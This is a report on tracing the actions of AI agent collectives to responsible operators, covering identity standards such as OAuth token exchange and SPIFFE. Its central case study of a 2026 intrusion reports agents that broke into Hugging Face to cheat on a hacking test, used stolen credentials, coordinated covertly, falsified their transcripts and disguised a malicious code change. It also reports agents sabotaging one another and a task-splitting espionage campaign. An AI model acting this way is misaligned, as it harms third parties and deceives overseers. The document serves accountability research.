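# Tracing the Collective Behaviour of AI Agents to Responsible Parties: Methods and Technical Standards

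## What has to be traced, and to whom

Attributing AI agents' behaviour means finding out which agents brought about an outcome and which people or organisations answer for them. Firms now let AI agents book travel, rewrite software, send messages and pay invoices, often with several working at once and across company boundaries. A person they harm may see only the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by the Australian government's industry department, defines attribution causally, as identifying whose actions led to an outcome, counting both the agents and the people or organisations they act for. It treats this as simple record keeping when there is only one agent, but when there are many, an investigator may struggle to find the fault in a long chain of actions, and some outcomes have no single fault.

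### The parties

An agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a web browser or a payment service. Unlike a chatbot that answers once and stops, an agent works in a loop. As Reid and colleagues describe it, the model plans a step, the software around the model turns the plan into an action, and the outcome returns to the model as input for the next step.

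Suppose a woman asks the assistant in a travel company's app to arrange a week in Lisbon. The assistant is an agent, and she is its principal, the person it acts for. The travel company is its operator, because the company deployed the agent and holds the account it runs under. The company rents the assistant's language model from a model vendor, which hosts the model on its own machines and keeps logs of the calls. The assistant starts two sub-agents, one to look for flights and one to look for a hotel, and the hotel sub-agent exchanges messages with a hotel's booking agent. That booking agent has a different operator, the hotel, and quite possibly a different model vendor.

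The four agents form a collective, meaning a set of agents whose actions jointly produce an outcome, whether or not anyone designed them to cooperate. One person can hold more than one of the human roles. For example, a programmer who runs a coding agent on a personal account is both operator and principal.

In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, Newport (2026) describes how ordinary coding tools use sub-agents. A main program breaks a step into smaller steps and sends each to a secondary loop of prompts, which may launch a third. This helps because many short, focused prompts tend to work better than one cluttered prompt. Unplanned collectives are harder to track. When Reid and colleagues consulted representatives of online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, they found that few organisations had deliberately connected their agents to one another, coding tools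 aside, but agents working for different employees could still come into contact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. A log that records only planned handoffs would miss that contact.

### Two questions

Operator attribution means tracing observed behaviour to the operator responsible for it. Component attribution means finding which agents and steps inside a collective caused an outcome. People often conflate the two, but answering one question may not answer the other.

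Suppose that in the Lisbon trip example, the hotel receives three hundred reservations for the same week in a single night, turns other guests away, and is left with empty rooms. If the payment details lead the hotel to the travel company, operator attribution has succeeded, and the hotel knows where to send its complaint. But the travel company still doesn't know what to fix. Its hotel sub-agent may have resent a request after every timeout, or the main assistant may have issued the same task three hundred times. Now suppose instead that the payment details lead nowhere, but the hotel's engineers replay the messages and discover that their own booking agent stopped sending confirmations, so the other agent kept trying. The engineers have found the step that went wrong, but they still don't know who ran the other agent.

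A court may need both answers. Srinivasan (2026) points out that without a record of the instructions and data passed at each handoff, a plaintiff can hardly show which agent in the chain caused the harm, and a judge has no evidence for dividing the fault. The "who" question can also have several parts. For cyber operations by states, *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and treats each as needing its own proof.

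Neither kind of attribution establishes who is to blame. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses in which someone can be responsible for an event: causing it, having a role with duties attached, being legally liable for it, and deserving moral credit or blame for it. It treats causing an event as necessary but not sufficient for either legal liability or moral responsibility. To identify causes, it uses the NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions. In the hotel case, the missing confirmations and the other agent's repeated retrying were together enough to produce the flood, and the set would not have been enough if either had been absent, so both count as causes. The test does not determine which mattered more, but a technical investigation that stops there is still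 useful because each party learns what to fix.

### Why collectives are harder to trace

The most obvious difficulty is that no one party holds all the evidence. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes how it is split between the service under attack and the agent's vendor. The service sees the harmful actions, the accounts and the network traffic, none of which identifies the vendor, the session or the customer behind the agent. The vendor has detailed logs tied to customer accounts, but cannot efficiently find the right session from an outside complaint. In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, for example, the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard means of identifying OpenAI as the vendor. The paper acknowledges that human intruders pose the same problem. Agents add a third party, the vendor, whose logs would often be enough to trace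 the attack if anyone could find the right entry.

How much a single investigator can see depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can, in principle, read every log. Under federated governance, several organisations join a common platform or agreement, and each relies on the shared rules to learn what the others' agents did. In open environments, an agent may deal with another agent that nobody vouches for, and the investigator may have no one to ask about it. The hotel and the travel company would be in the federated tier if both used a booking platform that bound them to common rules, and in the open tier if their agents met on the web without one.

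It can also be hard to say which AI acted. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with a story set in 2030. A householder accepts an offer from a Claude agent to speed up the home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself. Some of the AIs consult a service that runs on another company's model, a cluster of cheap open-source Qwen agents probes nearby routers, and an Alexa device coordinates with the rest. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's. The trail leads to an agent that identified itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" and authorised one of the routes. Nobody claims that agent, and the Qwen agents were shut down months ago. It is unclear whether the story contains one Claude or eighteen, or whether the Qwen agents count separately.

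Arbel, Goldstein and Salib distinguish two kinds of AI identity that the law might require. "Thin" identity ties each action of an AI to some human principal, much as banking rules tie each transaction to a known customer. "Thick" identity sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law could penalise the AI itself. Such penalties work only if the units match the goals, which they illustrate with twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna always gets the blame. Punishing Anna will never deter Betty if Betty cares nothing for her. But if each twin is content so long as either of them gets her way, the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

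Such units are hard to define for AIs. An agent's model, instructions and memory can each change until nothing of the original remains. Some instances last for one task and others for years. Someone may copy an agent's model alone or the whole conversation so far, and then two successors have an equal claim to be the original. Researchers also cannot read an agent's goals from the billions of numbers that make up its model, and two agents that behave alike may have different goals.

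Tracing can work with much less than thick identity. Reid and colleagues treat each running instance as an agent with its own context. If an operator numbers every instance and logs when it started, what started it and when it ended, an investigator can report that instance 14 approved the route without deciding whether instances 14 and 15 are the same agent. This convention doesn't help anyone who wants to punish an AI, but Porter and colleagues would not count that as a loss, since they hold that AI systems can have tasks but no legal or moral duties. The convention is also harder to apply when several instances write to one memory and a later action draws on all of them. And it depends on operators keeping records, which they may prefer not to do. As Arbel and colleagues observe, everyone who makes or uses AIs risks liability and so has a reason to want their actions to be hard to trace,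 and starting another instance is vastly easier than stealing a human identity.

The last difficulty would remain even with perfect logs. Reid and colleagues argue that failures in a multi-agent system "do not decompose across individual agents" and that the system as a whole can behave in ways that no single agent's design fully predicts. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which several Claude agents worked in one codebase under slightly different instructions, some to convert it to one programming language and some to another. Each instruction was harmless on its own, but the agents tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware. An investigator could name the agent that wrote the first piece of malware, but that would leave out much of the explanation, because the conflict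 came from the combination of instructions.

The same thing can happen by design. In a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group had Claude divide an espionage operation into innocent-looking tasks and hand them to sub-agents. A reviewer who read only one sub-agent's log might have found little to object to.

### The problem of many hands

In 1980 Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named this difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson rejected two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole body collectively, and argued for judging each person by what they caused and willed. That approach needs good records of individual contributions. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*,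 doubts that individual shares of blame always add up to the whole. Thousands of British patients received contaminated blood products from the National Health Service, and many of the people involved may each bear only a little of the blame. The state itself, as a group that can act, would then be responsible for the rest.

AI agents make the problem worse. In a human organisation, the chain of command shows who bears ultimate responsibility. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) finds no equivalent among agents: the orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work, has nominal authority but sees little of its sub-agents' reasoning, while a sub-agent controls the action without knowing the wider context. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) cites corporate law as an encouraging precedent, because it holds a firm liable without first determining which employees were responsible.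 The comparison holds for a collective with one operator, since there is a firm to sue. It is much weaker for the hotel and the travel company, whose agents produced three hundred bookings between them but belong to no common legal body.

### "Swarm" and "swarm-level attribution"

Writers on AI often call a collective of agents a swarm, but the phrase "swarm-level attribution" has no settled use, and no technical standard appears to define it. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* notes that even researchers who study ants and robots have no strict definition of a swarm, though they usually expect group behaviour to emerge without central control. Many of the "swarms" in commercial coding tools hardly meet that expectation, because a main agent directs the others.

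Recent authors use the word for quite different things:

| Source | What "swarm" refers to | What it means for tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Newport | Prompt loops that one program launches | One operator, whose own logs could cover everything |
| Anderson | OpenAI agents that coordinated through channels nobody intended | One operator, but no planned record of the coordination |
| Schroeder and colleagues | AI agents in influence campaigns | An operator with every reason to hide |
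| Bariach and Law | Populations of agents whose interactions defeat prediction from individual training | Possibly many operators and no common log |

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) covers the influence campaigns, and *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) covers the mixed populations. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) makes the distinction that matters most for tracing, between a population with one owner and agents with many owners that routinely deal with one another.

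*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) proposes the nearest thing to a measurable definition of a swarm. It would grade a suspected swarm on several scales, including how far its members keep persistent identities, adapt to feedback and divide up tasks, using evidence from single accounts, networks of accounts and the whole system. For example, if a platform closes some accounts and the remaining ones take over their work, that suggests coordination. Such measures could show that a group of accounts acts together but not who runs it, so the phrase "swarm-level attribution" could easily overstate what an investigator has established.

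### Hashes, signatures and access tokens

Most technical methods of tracing rest on three tools that computer systems already use every day.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, called a hash, which is 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Designers choose the function so that nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the file, or find two files with the same hash. The hotel could deposit the hash of tonight's log with an outsider, keep the log itself private, and prove months later that it had changed nothing. The hash would not prove that the entries were true. It would also help little if the hotel kept the only copy of the hash next to the log, since anyone who altered the log could compute a new hash to match.

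A digital signature shows which key someone used to approve a message. The signer holds two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Software combines the message, usually in the form of its hash, with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature fits both the message and the key, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. To connect the key to a name, a trusted authority can sign a statement, called a certificate, that the public key belongs to, say, the travel company. A valid signature proves only that somebody with the private key signed, and that could be a thief who copied it.

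An access token is closer to a hotel key card. After the woman logs in to her airline account and approves the assistant's request, the airline issues a string of characters that the assistant includes with each later request. The token can limit what its holder may do and for how long, so the assistant might be able to book seats until midnight but not change her password. The airline may also sign the token so that its other systems can check it without contacting the issuer. Many tokens work for whoever holds them. If the assistant passes hers to the flight sub-agent, the airline's log will record the woman's account for every request, but not which agent sent it.

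## How the agents behind the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion were traced

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had broken into its production servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gave a fairly full account of the agents' actions, but it named no operator and left open whether they used a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or a model that anyone can download. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They had been taking an internal test of hacking ability and, without OpenAI's knowledge, had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on it.

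### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort real alarms from noise, flagged the intrusion. The company then had AI agents read the attack log, which held more than 17,000 events. Within hours it had a timeline, a list of the credentials the intruders had touched, and a way to tell real damage from decoy activity. It had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests full of attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

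Much of the evidence came from the agents' own logs. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the technical timeline that Hugging Face published in late July. The agents had taken over a machine outside both OpenAI and Hugging Face to use as a base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while shutting them out. Most victims of an intrusion never see such logs. Hugging Face matched them with its own to reconstruct about 17,600 actions, in some 6,280 clusters, that the agents took between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July.

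Even so, the accounts in that record belonged to people who had not run the agents. The outside machine was a workspace that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had set up. The agents first got into Hugging Face with the credentials of ordinary users, which they had found exposed online. They stored files in an account whose owner's credential had also leaked, at a service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1". OpenAI later counted four such accounts on four services. Accusing the account holders would have been a mistake, and blaming the wrong country could have been worse. Schneier says the intrusion would have been an international crisis if the model had been Chinese. Until 20 July, neither company could rule out a Chinese model.

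### How the two investigations met

According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, the company first contacted Hugging Face about the intrusion on 17 July, as a customer, to find out whether the intruders had reached any OpenAI data.

OpenAI began tracing the intrusion to its own agents after detecting a different attack. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted the company to unusual activity involving Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages to agents inside its research environment. Agents had been attacking OpenAI's own systems, activity that the report treats as separate from the Hugging Face intrusion. Responders connected the alert to runs of ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a string of characters called a flag. They also found that agents in an earlier run had been keeping material in the Organization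 1 account.

The link to Hugging Face followed on 20 July, in three steps:

1. Among the files it had preserved from the Organization 1 account, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials, and it asked Hugging Face to replace them.
2. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own intrusion.
3. Hugging Face also reported that the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server, meaning its name on the network, and the same Organization 1 account had turned up in its investigation.

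The credentials alone were weak evidence, because two separate intruders can steal the same password. OpenAI says only that the overlap made a connection possible. The hostname and the shared storage account were much stronger evidence, because an unrelated intruder would have had little reason to involve OpenAI's package server and even less to use the same account as OpenAI's agents.

OpenAI's announcement the next day said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That was true of the 19 July alert, but OpenAI learned from Hugging Face's reply what else its agents had done. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this the best detail in OpenAI's August talk at the Black Hat security conference.

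By 20 July, nine days had passed since agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, seven since Hugging Face shut them out, and four since it publicly disclosed the intrusion. The match could easily have taken longer, because it depended on later agents setting off an alert, on earlier ones having left stolen credentials where OpenAI would find them, and on OpenAI choosing to report what it found. An operator with something to hide would not have contacted Hugging Face, which had no practical way to make an operator come forward. Canaries, which are distinctive signals planted where an agent will read them, are meant to close this gap.

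OpenAI had also missed warnings before the intrusion. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team noticed agents leaving one another messages on Artifactory and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June another alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the server, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the server offline and fixed the flaw they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders of that response did not know how significant the message board was. If they had, they would have had good reason to check their own test runs on 16 July, when they read that a swarm of agents had attacked Hugging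 Face.

In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs also used exposed Hugging Face credentials and created a repository on the site. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July intrusion, so an investigator who linked the two because the operator, target and method match would be claiming too much.

### Counting the agents involved

After OpenAI came forward, it was still unclear which of its agents had done what. OpenAI was the operator, model vendor and principal, so it held nearly all of the inside evidence. Component attribution still took weeks, even though the conditions for it are rarely easier.

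OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and that about 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, each supposed to work alone. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

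These figures come from two datasets. The first was a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries, from which the researchers reconstructed more than 70,000 messages and files. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI found 1,196 of these transcripts by searching its test runs for the board's address. To count the attackers, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript and flag any agent that attacked Hugging Face or clearly acted in support of the attack, for example by looking for exposed credentials. The 700 therefore include agents that may never have connected to Hugging Face's servers.

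The researchers' best safeguard was checking whether they were missing transcripts. On the first two visits they had only about 285, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could identify the agent behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the first set of transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a larger set, and on a new sample the researchers traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that posted them and six more to a likely author. In most of those six cases, the transcript had been cut short or a reset of the agent's computing environment had erased part of it.

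To establish the order of events, the researchers had to estimate when each action happened, because the transcripts gave no times for individual actions. They based the estimates on moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. An error of that size could easily lead researchers to credit the wrong agent with a discovery. In one case an agent appeared to have falsified its transcript before the message board existed, and the researchers concluded that the date was probably wrong or that the event wasn't falsification.

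### How far to trust the investigation

Many of the transcripts contained millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so a team of three could not read them in six days. METR and Redwood delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, using roughly $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided. The analysis agents made mistakes that the researchers didn't catch for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

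The analysis agents also tended to side with the agents they were investigating. One of the attackers had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, under a label that made it look like routine diagnostics. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first might have overstated how worrying it was, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR found no specific case of lying but could not rule it out, a reasonable concern given that the model doing the analysis was also one of the two that carried out the attack.

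OpenAI limited the inquiry to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of the researchers' data came from the last week of it. The agreement excluded the agents' behaviour in training, their later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's response. The researchers could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment, and it says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions apart from what the text points out. It also admits that some of its drafting and redaction decisions reflected a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

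Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, criticised the narrow window and the omission from OpenAI's own report of the prompt it had given the agents. METR says that the instructions told each agent to use only the intended flaw, but outsiders can't judge how much the prompt contributed without seeing its wording. Some critics refused to call the investigation independent because OpenAI could strike out passages and could decline to invite the researchers next time. That objection seems strongest for the questions that OpenAI excluded, such as whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. The head counts are better supported because of the sampling test, though OpenAI supplied the data for that too.

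### Why it was hard to tell one agent from another

OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same Artifactory credential, a design fault that meant logins could not be traced to individual agents. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads after the July crash, but the agents then found a way to leave messages without logging in.

The agents made up the names on their messages. The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its assigned task. Another agent with the same task later introduced itself as PHASEONE[big], where the brackets mark a word that OpenAI withheld. The researchers at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of some project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

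Agents could post under each other's names. On 13 July one admitted that it had done so by accident and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 of them had posted public keys and sent 429 signed messages, but the keys were not linked to particular runs on OpenAI's machines. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The researchers could match names to runs because the transcripts recorded agents writing the messages. An investigator with access only to the board could not have verified the names.

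Many agents contributed to the intrusion, so identifying them all would still not have settled which one caused it. On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 came across a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked the board whether anyone had credentials for the site. Agent 38148c took up the search, probably on instructions from a third agent, MARB051, and found working credentials the next day. Early on 11 July, 38148c also found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon, JAN183411 became the first to run commands on the servers, and it later directed much of the attack.

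PHASEONE[big], the most prominent organiser on the board, worked mainly on finding ways to fool the test's automated scorer, and METR does not count it among the primary coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work on to others. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine had at some point received an assignment that traced back to it. Around 01:30 on 12 July, for reasons the researchers never learned, many of the agents stopped at once, including every leading coordinator the researchers had identified.

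Some decisions also involved more than one agent. OpenAI describes an agent that planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after recognising that this was unauthorised. A second agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Explaining the decision requires both agents' records.

The transcripts also changed the explanation of why the agents attacked. Hugging Face had inferred from the logs available to it that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR and Redwood looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Many already knew how to produce the flag by cheating, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it and hoped to learn how to get past that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. These classifications fit what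 the agents wrote to one another, but the researchers had no time to verify them carefully.

Part of the cause was the test itself, which set many of the agents tasks they probably could not complete. OpenAI reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. An investigator looking only for a guilty agent would miss the test's role.

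### Falsified transcripts

The transcripts were the best evidence available, but METR and Redwood found that agents had falsified part of the record in at least 96 of them, about 7% of the total. The agents were mainly trying to fool the automated scorer, and their reasoning contains little about deceiving people. Every case the researchers found was a small and obvious experiment. But their search missed at least one falsification they knew about from other evidence, and more skilful ones would have been harder to spot.

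According to OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because METR's researchers saw altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. OpenAI's monitors may read a different record, or its review may have missed the cases METR found. Which explanation is correct matters to anyone who relies on a company's logs.

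The message board raises a similar doubt. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages there but never saw one succeed. But by 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the systems that ran the board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until the next day. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed anything that mattered, but it could not be sure because there was no tamper-evident log to compare with the copy.

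## Binding each agent to an operator

OpenAI could not trace logins on its package server to individual agents because many agents shared one credential. The obvious remedy is to give each agent its own credential, showing what the agent is, who runs it and whose authority it is using. Most of the technology for this already exists, because companies have long needed to control which of their programs may call which others. It works fairly well when one agent acts for one person inside one company, but less well when agents delegate work to other agents or use another company's systems.

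### Impersonation and delegation

Suppose that Ana, an office manager at a printing firm, asks the firm's AI agent to buy paper. The quickest way to set this up is to give the agent her password, or the access token she receives when she logs in. The agent can then do anything at the supplier that Ana can, and the supplier's log lists every order under her name. If 4,000 reams arrive instead of 40, the log won't show whether Ana typed the wrong number or the agent misread her request.

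*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones et al., RFC 8693) calls this impersonation. It extends OAuth, which lets people give one service access to their account at another without sharing their password. When an agent impersonates Ana, the supplier cannot tell the two apart. The alternative is delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity and the supplier can see that it is dealing with an agent acting for Ana.

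Agents often impersonate their users because it is easy. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people now routinely give agents their personal and work credentials. An agent that runs on an employee's laptop under the employee's account impersonates that person even if no one hands over any credentials. NIST worries mainly about losing non-repudiation, which means having evidence strong enough that a party can't later deny what it did. Banks and hospitals depend on non-repudiation, but a user whose agent logs in as her can plausibly deny placing an order.

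Many other firms run their agents on a shared API key, in effect a long password for programs. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources, cites an estimate that 45.6% of organisations do this, while only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities. A shared key fails differently from a borrowed login. The supplier learns which firm placed the order, so operator attribution may succeed, but neither company can tell which of the firm's agents was responsible.

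### How a token records each handoff

RFC 8693 gives agents a way to delegate authority and record the delegation. Suppose the printing firm runs an authorisation server, which issues tokens, and the supplier has agreed to accept tokens that this server signs. Each token is a short list of named fields. The `sub` (subject) field identifies the person whose authority the token carries, and the `act` (actor) field identifies whoever is using that authority on the person's behalf. The `aud` (audience) field identifies the service that should receive the token, and the `scope` field lists what the holder may do.

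Ana logs in and asks for paper. The purchasing agent receives a token that mentions only her:

```
{ "aud": "purchasing-agent",
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "search order approve" }
```

The purchasing agent decides to have a sub-agent place the order. It sends the authorisation server two tokens, Ana's and one that proves its own identity. The server checks both and issues a new token for the call to the sub-agent:

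```
{ "aud": "order-subagent",
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "search order",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" } }
```

The sub-agent then makes an exchange of its own. It sends in the token it has just received, together with proof of its own identity, and gets back a token for the supplier:

```
{ "aud": "supplier",
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "order",
  "act": { "sub": "order-subagent",
           "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" } } }
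```

The outermost `act` names the current actor, the sub-agent, and the `act` nested inside it names the previous actor, the purchasing agent. A further handoff would add another layer. When 4,000 reams arrive, the supplier can tell the printing firm that its ordering sub-agent placed the order under Ana's authority. In this example the scope also narrows at each step, so the sub-agent can order paper but can't approve an invoice. The RFC recommends limiting scope but does not require each handoff to narrow it.

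Under the RFC, the supplier must consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor when it decides whether to allow the order. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the supplier may not refuse the order just because it no longer trusts the purchasing agent named in the nested field. An investigator can still use that field afterwards to trace the order. But a service has little reason to check a field it never relies on, so mistakes in the history could easily go unnoticed until someone needs it.

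The authorisation server signs the final token as a whole, but the RFC does not require the purchasing agent, or whoever issued its token, to sign the earlier step separately. *OAuth Actor Receipts*, a proposed extension, points out that the supplier therefore has to trust the latest issuer to have preserved the chain faithfully. That may be fine when one firm's server issued every token, but it is harder to justify when the chain crosses three companies and the last one is a suspect. A careless server could also produce a false chain by accepting Ana's token from one task and an agent's token from another, then signing a token that joins them. An optional field, `may_act`, reduces this danger by stating in advance who may act for Ana.

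The history is complete only if the agents use the system fully. If the purchasing agent sends the server Ana's token without its own, the server can issue only an impersonation token, which names Ana alone. If the purchasing agent gives its own token to the sub-agent, the sub-agent never appears in the history. A firm can therefore adopt RFC 8693 in full and still have logs that attribute the agents' actions to Ana. An exchange also doesn't tie the new token closely to the old one, so the sub-agent's token could still work after Ana's firm revoked her original token.

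Engineers have proposed several repairs:

- *OAuth Actor Receipts* would add independently signed evidence for the earlier handoffs.
- Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, set out rules for extending, disclosing and checking a chain across successive exchanges.
- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, would make different kinds of token describe actors in the same way, and would record what type of actor each one is.

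All three are drafts. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain trace authority back to the person who started it. They add that each step should narrow the permissions, but services have no shared vocabulary for them, and signatures won't solve that problem. If the printing firm's token grants "order" and the supplier's systems use "purchase-standard", no program can determine whether the second permission is wider than the first.

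### Identifying the running software

In the example, each agent proved its own identity to the authorisation server. Workload identity is the usual way to do this, a workload being any running program or service. The best-established system is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). Otsuka and colleagues describe how its reference software, SPIRE, issues an identity:

1. The operator registers a name for the purchasing agent, along with properties that its process should have, such as the system account it runs under and the hash of its software image.
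2. A SPIRE helper program runs on each machine. When a process asks for the purchasing agent's identity, the helper inspects the process to see whether its properties match.
3. If they match, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate or token in that name. Another program on the same machine can't obtain it merely by asking.

Two programs with such certificates can prove their identities to each other, but only over a single connection. If the sub-agent calls a gateway that then calls the supplier, the supplier can verify the gateway's identity but not the sub-agent's. The Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group is developing ways to carry identity across several connections. It is part of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. In one draft submitted to the group, the agent signs each request with a private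 key. The signature covers details such as the address and the time, so a thief who copies the token can't use it without the key.

Ordinary access tokens lack that protection, so anyone who holds one can use it. Flanagan (2026) compares them to cash in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*. Binding the token to a key makes the name in a log much better evidence of who acted, but an intruder who controls the agent's machine could still get the legitimate software to sign.

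According to Otsuka and colleagues, the payments company Block already runs SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production. The combination is therefore practical, at least for a large technology company. However, one of the main drafts describing it for AI agents still had the placeholder "TODO Security" instead of a security analysis.

A name like "purchasing-agent" may refer to a program, which the printing firm could run on fifty machines. It may also refer to one running instance of that program, such as the copy that started at 9:14 on Tuesday, or to a sub-agent that the instance created for a single task. If the program has a bug, the program's name is enough to identify what needs fixing. If one instance read a poisoned web page, the investigator needs to know which instance it was, because the other forty-nine worked correctly. If a sub-agent misunderstood good instructions from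 the main agent, the investigator can trace the error to the sub-agent only if it has its own identity.

SPIFFE was built for programs and services, and how well it separates individual agents depends on the operator. Two copies of the same software under the same account can match the same registered properties, so they may receive the same name. Sub-agents are harder to tell apart, since many are extra loops of prompts inside one program. SPIRE inspects processes, so it may be unable to distinguish a main agent from its sub-agents. The operator would have to issue each sub-agent a credential itself.

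The standards community has not settled which of these to name. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that a joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE groups at the IETF's 127th meeting discussed this confusion between a piece of software and an instance of it. She asks what a service that deals with a sub-agent needs to know, and doubts that everyone in a transaction needs every answer. For tracing, the supplier probably needs only a reference number that the printing firm can match to a particular sub-agent in its own records.

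Agents on laptops need a different arrangement, because they usually run under their user's account. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) demonstrates one for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex include a session number in the settings they pass to any tool they launch. When the tool asks for cloud credentials, Steele's program reads that number and sends it to a login server. A feature of the latest Mac operating system lets the server verify that the request came from an untampered copy of the program.

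The resulting entry in Amazon's log identifies the user the session acted for ("aidan"), the agent (Amp), the Amp session, and the laptop's serial number. If an agent deletes a storage folder, an engineer can use the entry to find the conversation in which that happened. Steele calls agent detection best-effort, because a malicious agent could clear the settings before launching the tool and pass for a human. The program is meant to improve operations, and in Steele's experience most agents don't try to hide.

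### From a running agent to a legal person

None of this helps much if the supplier has never heard of the printing firm, because a certificate can prove that the same "purchasing-agent" has called twice without showing the supplier whom it could sue.

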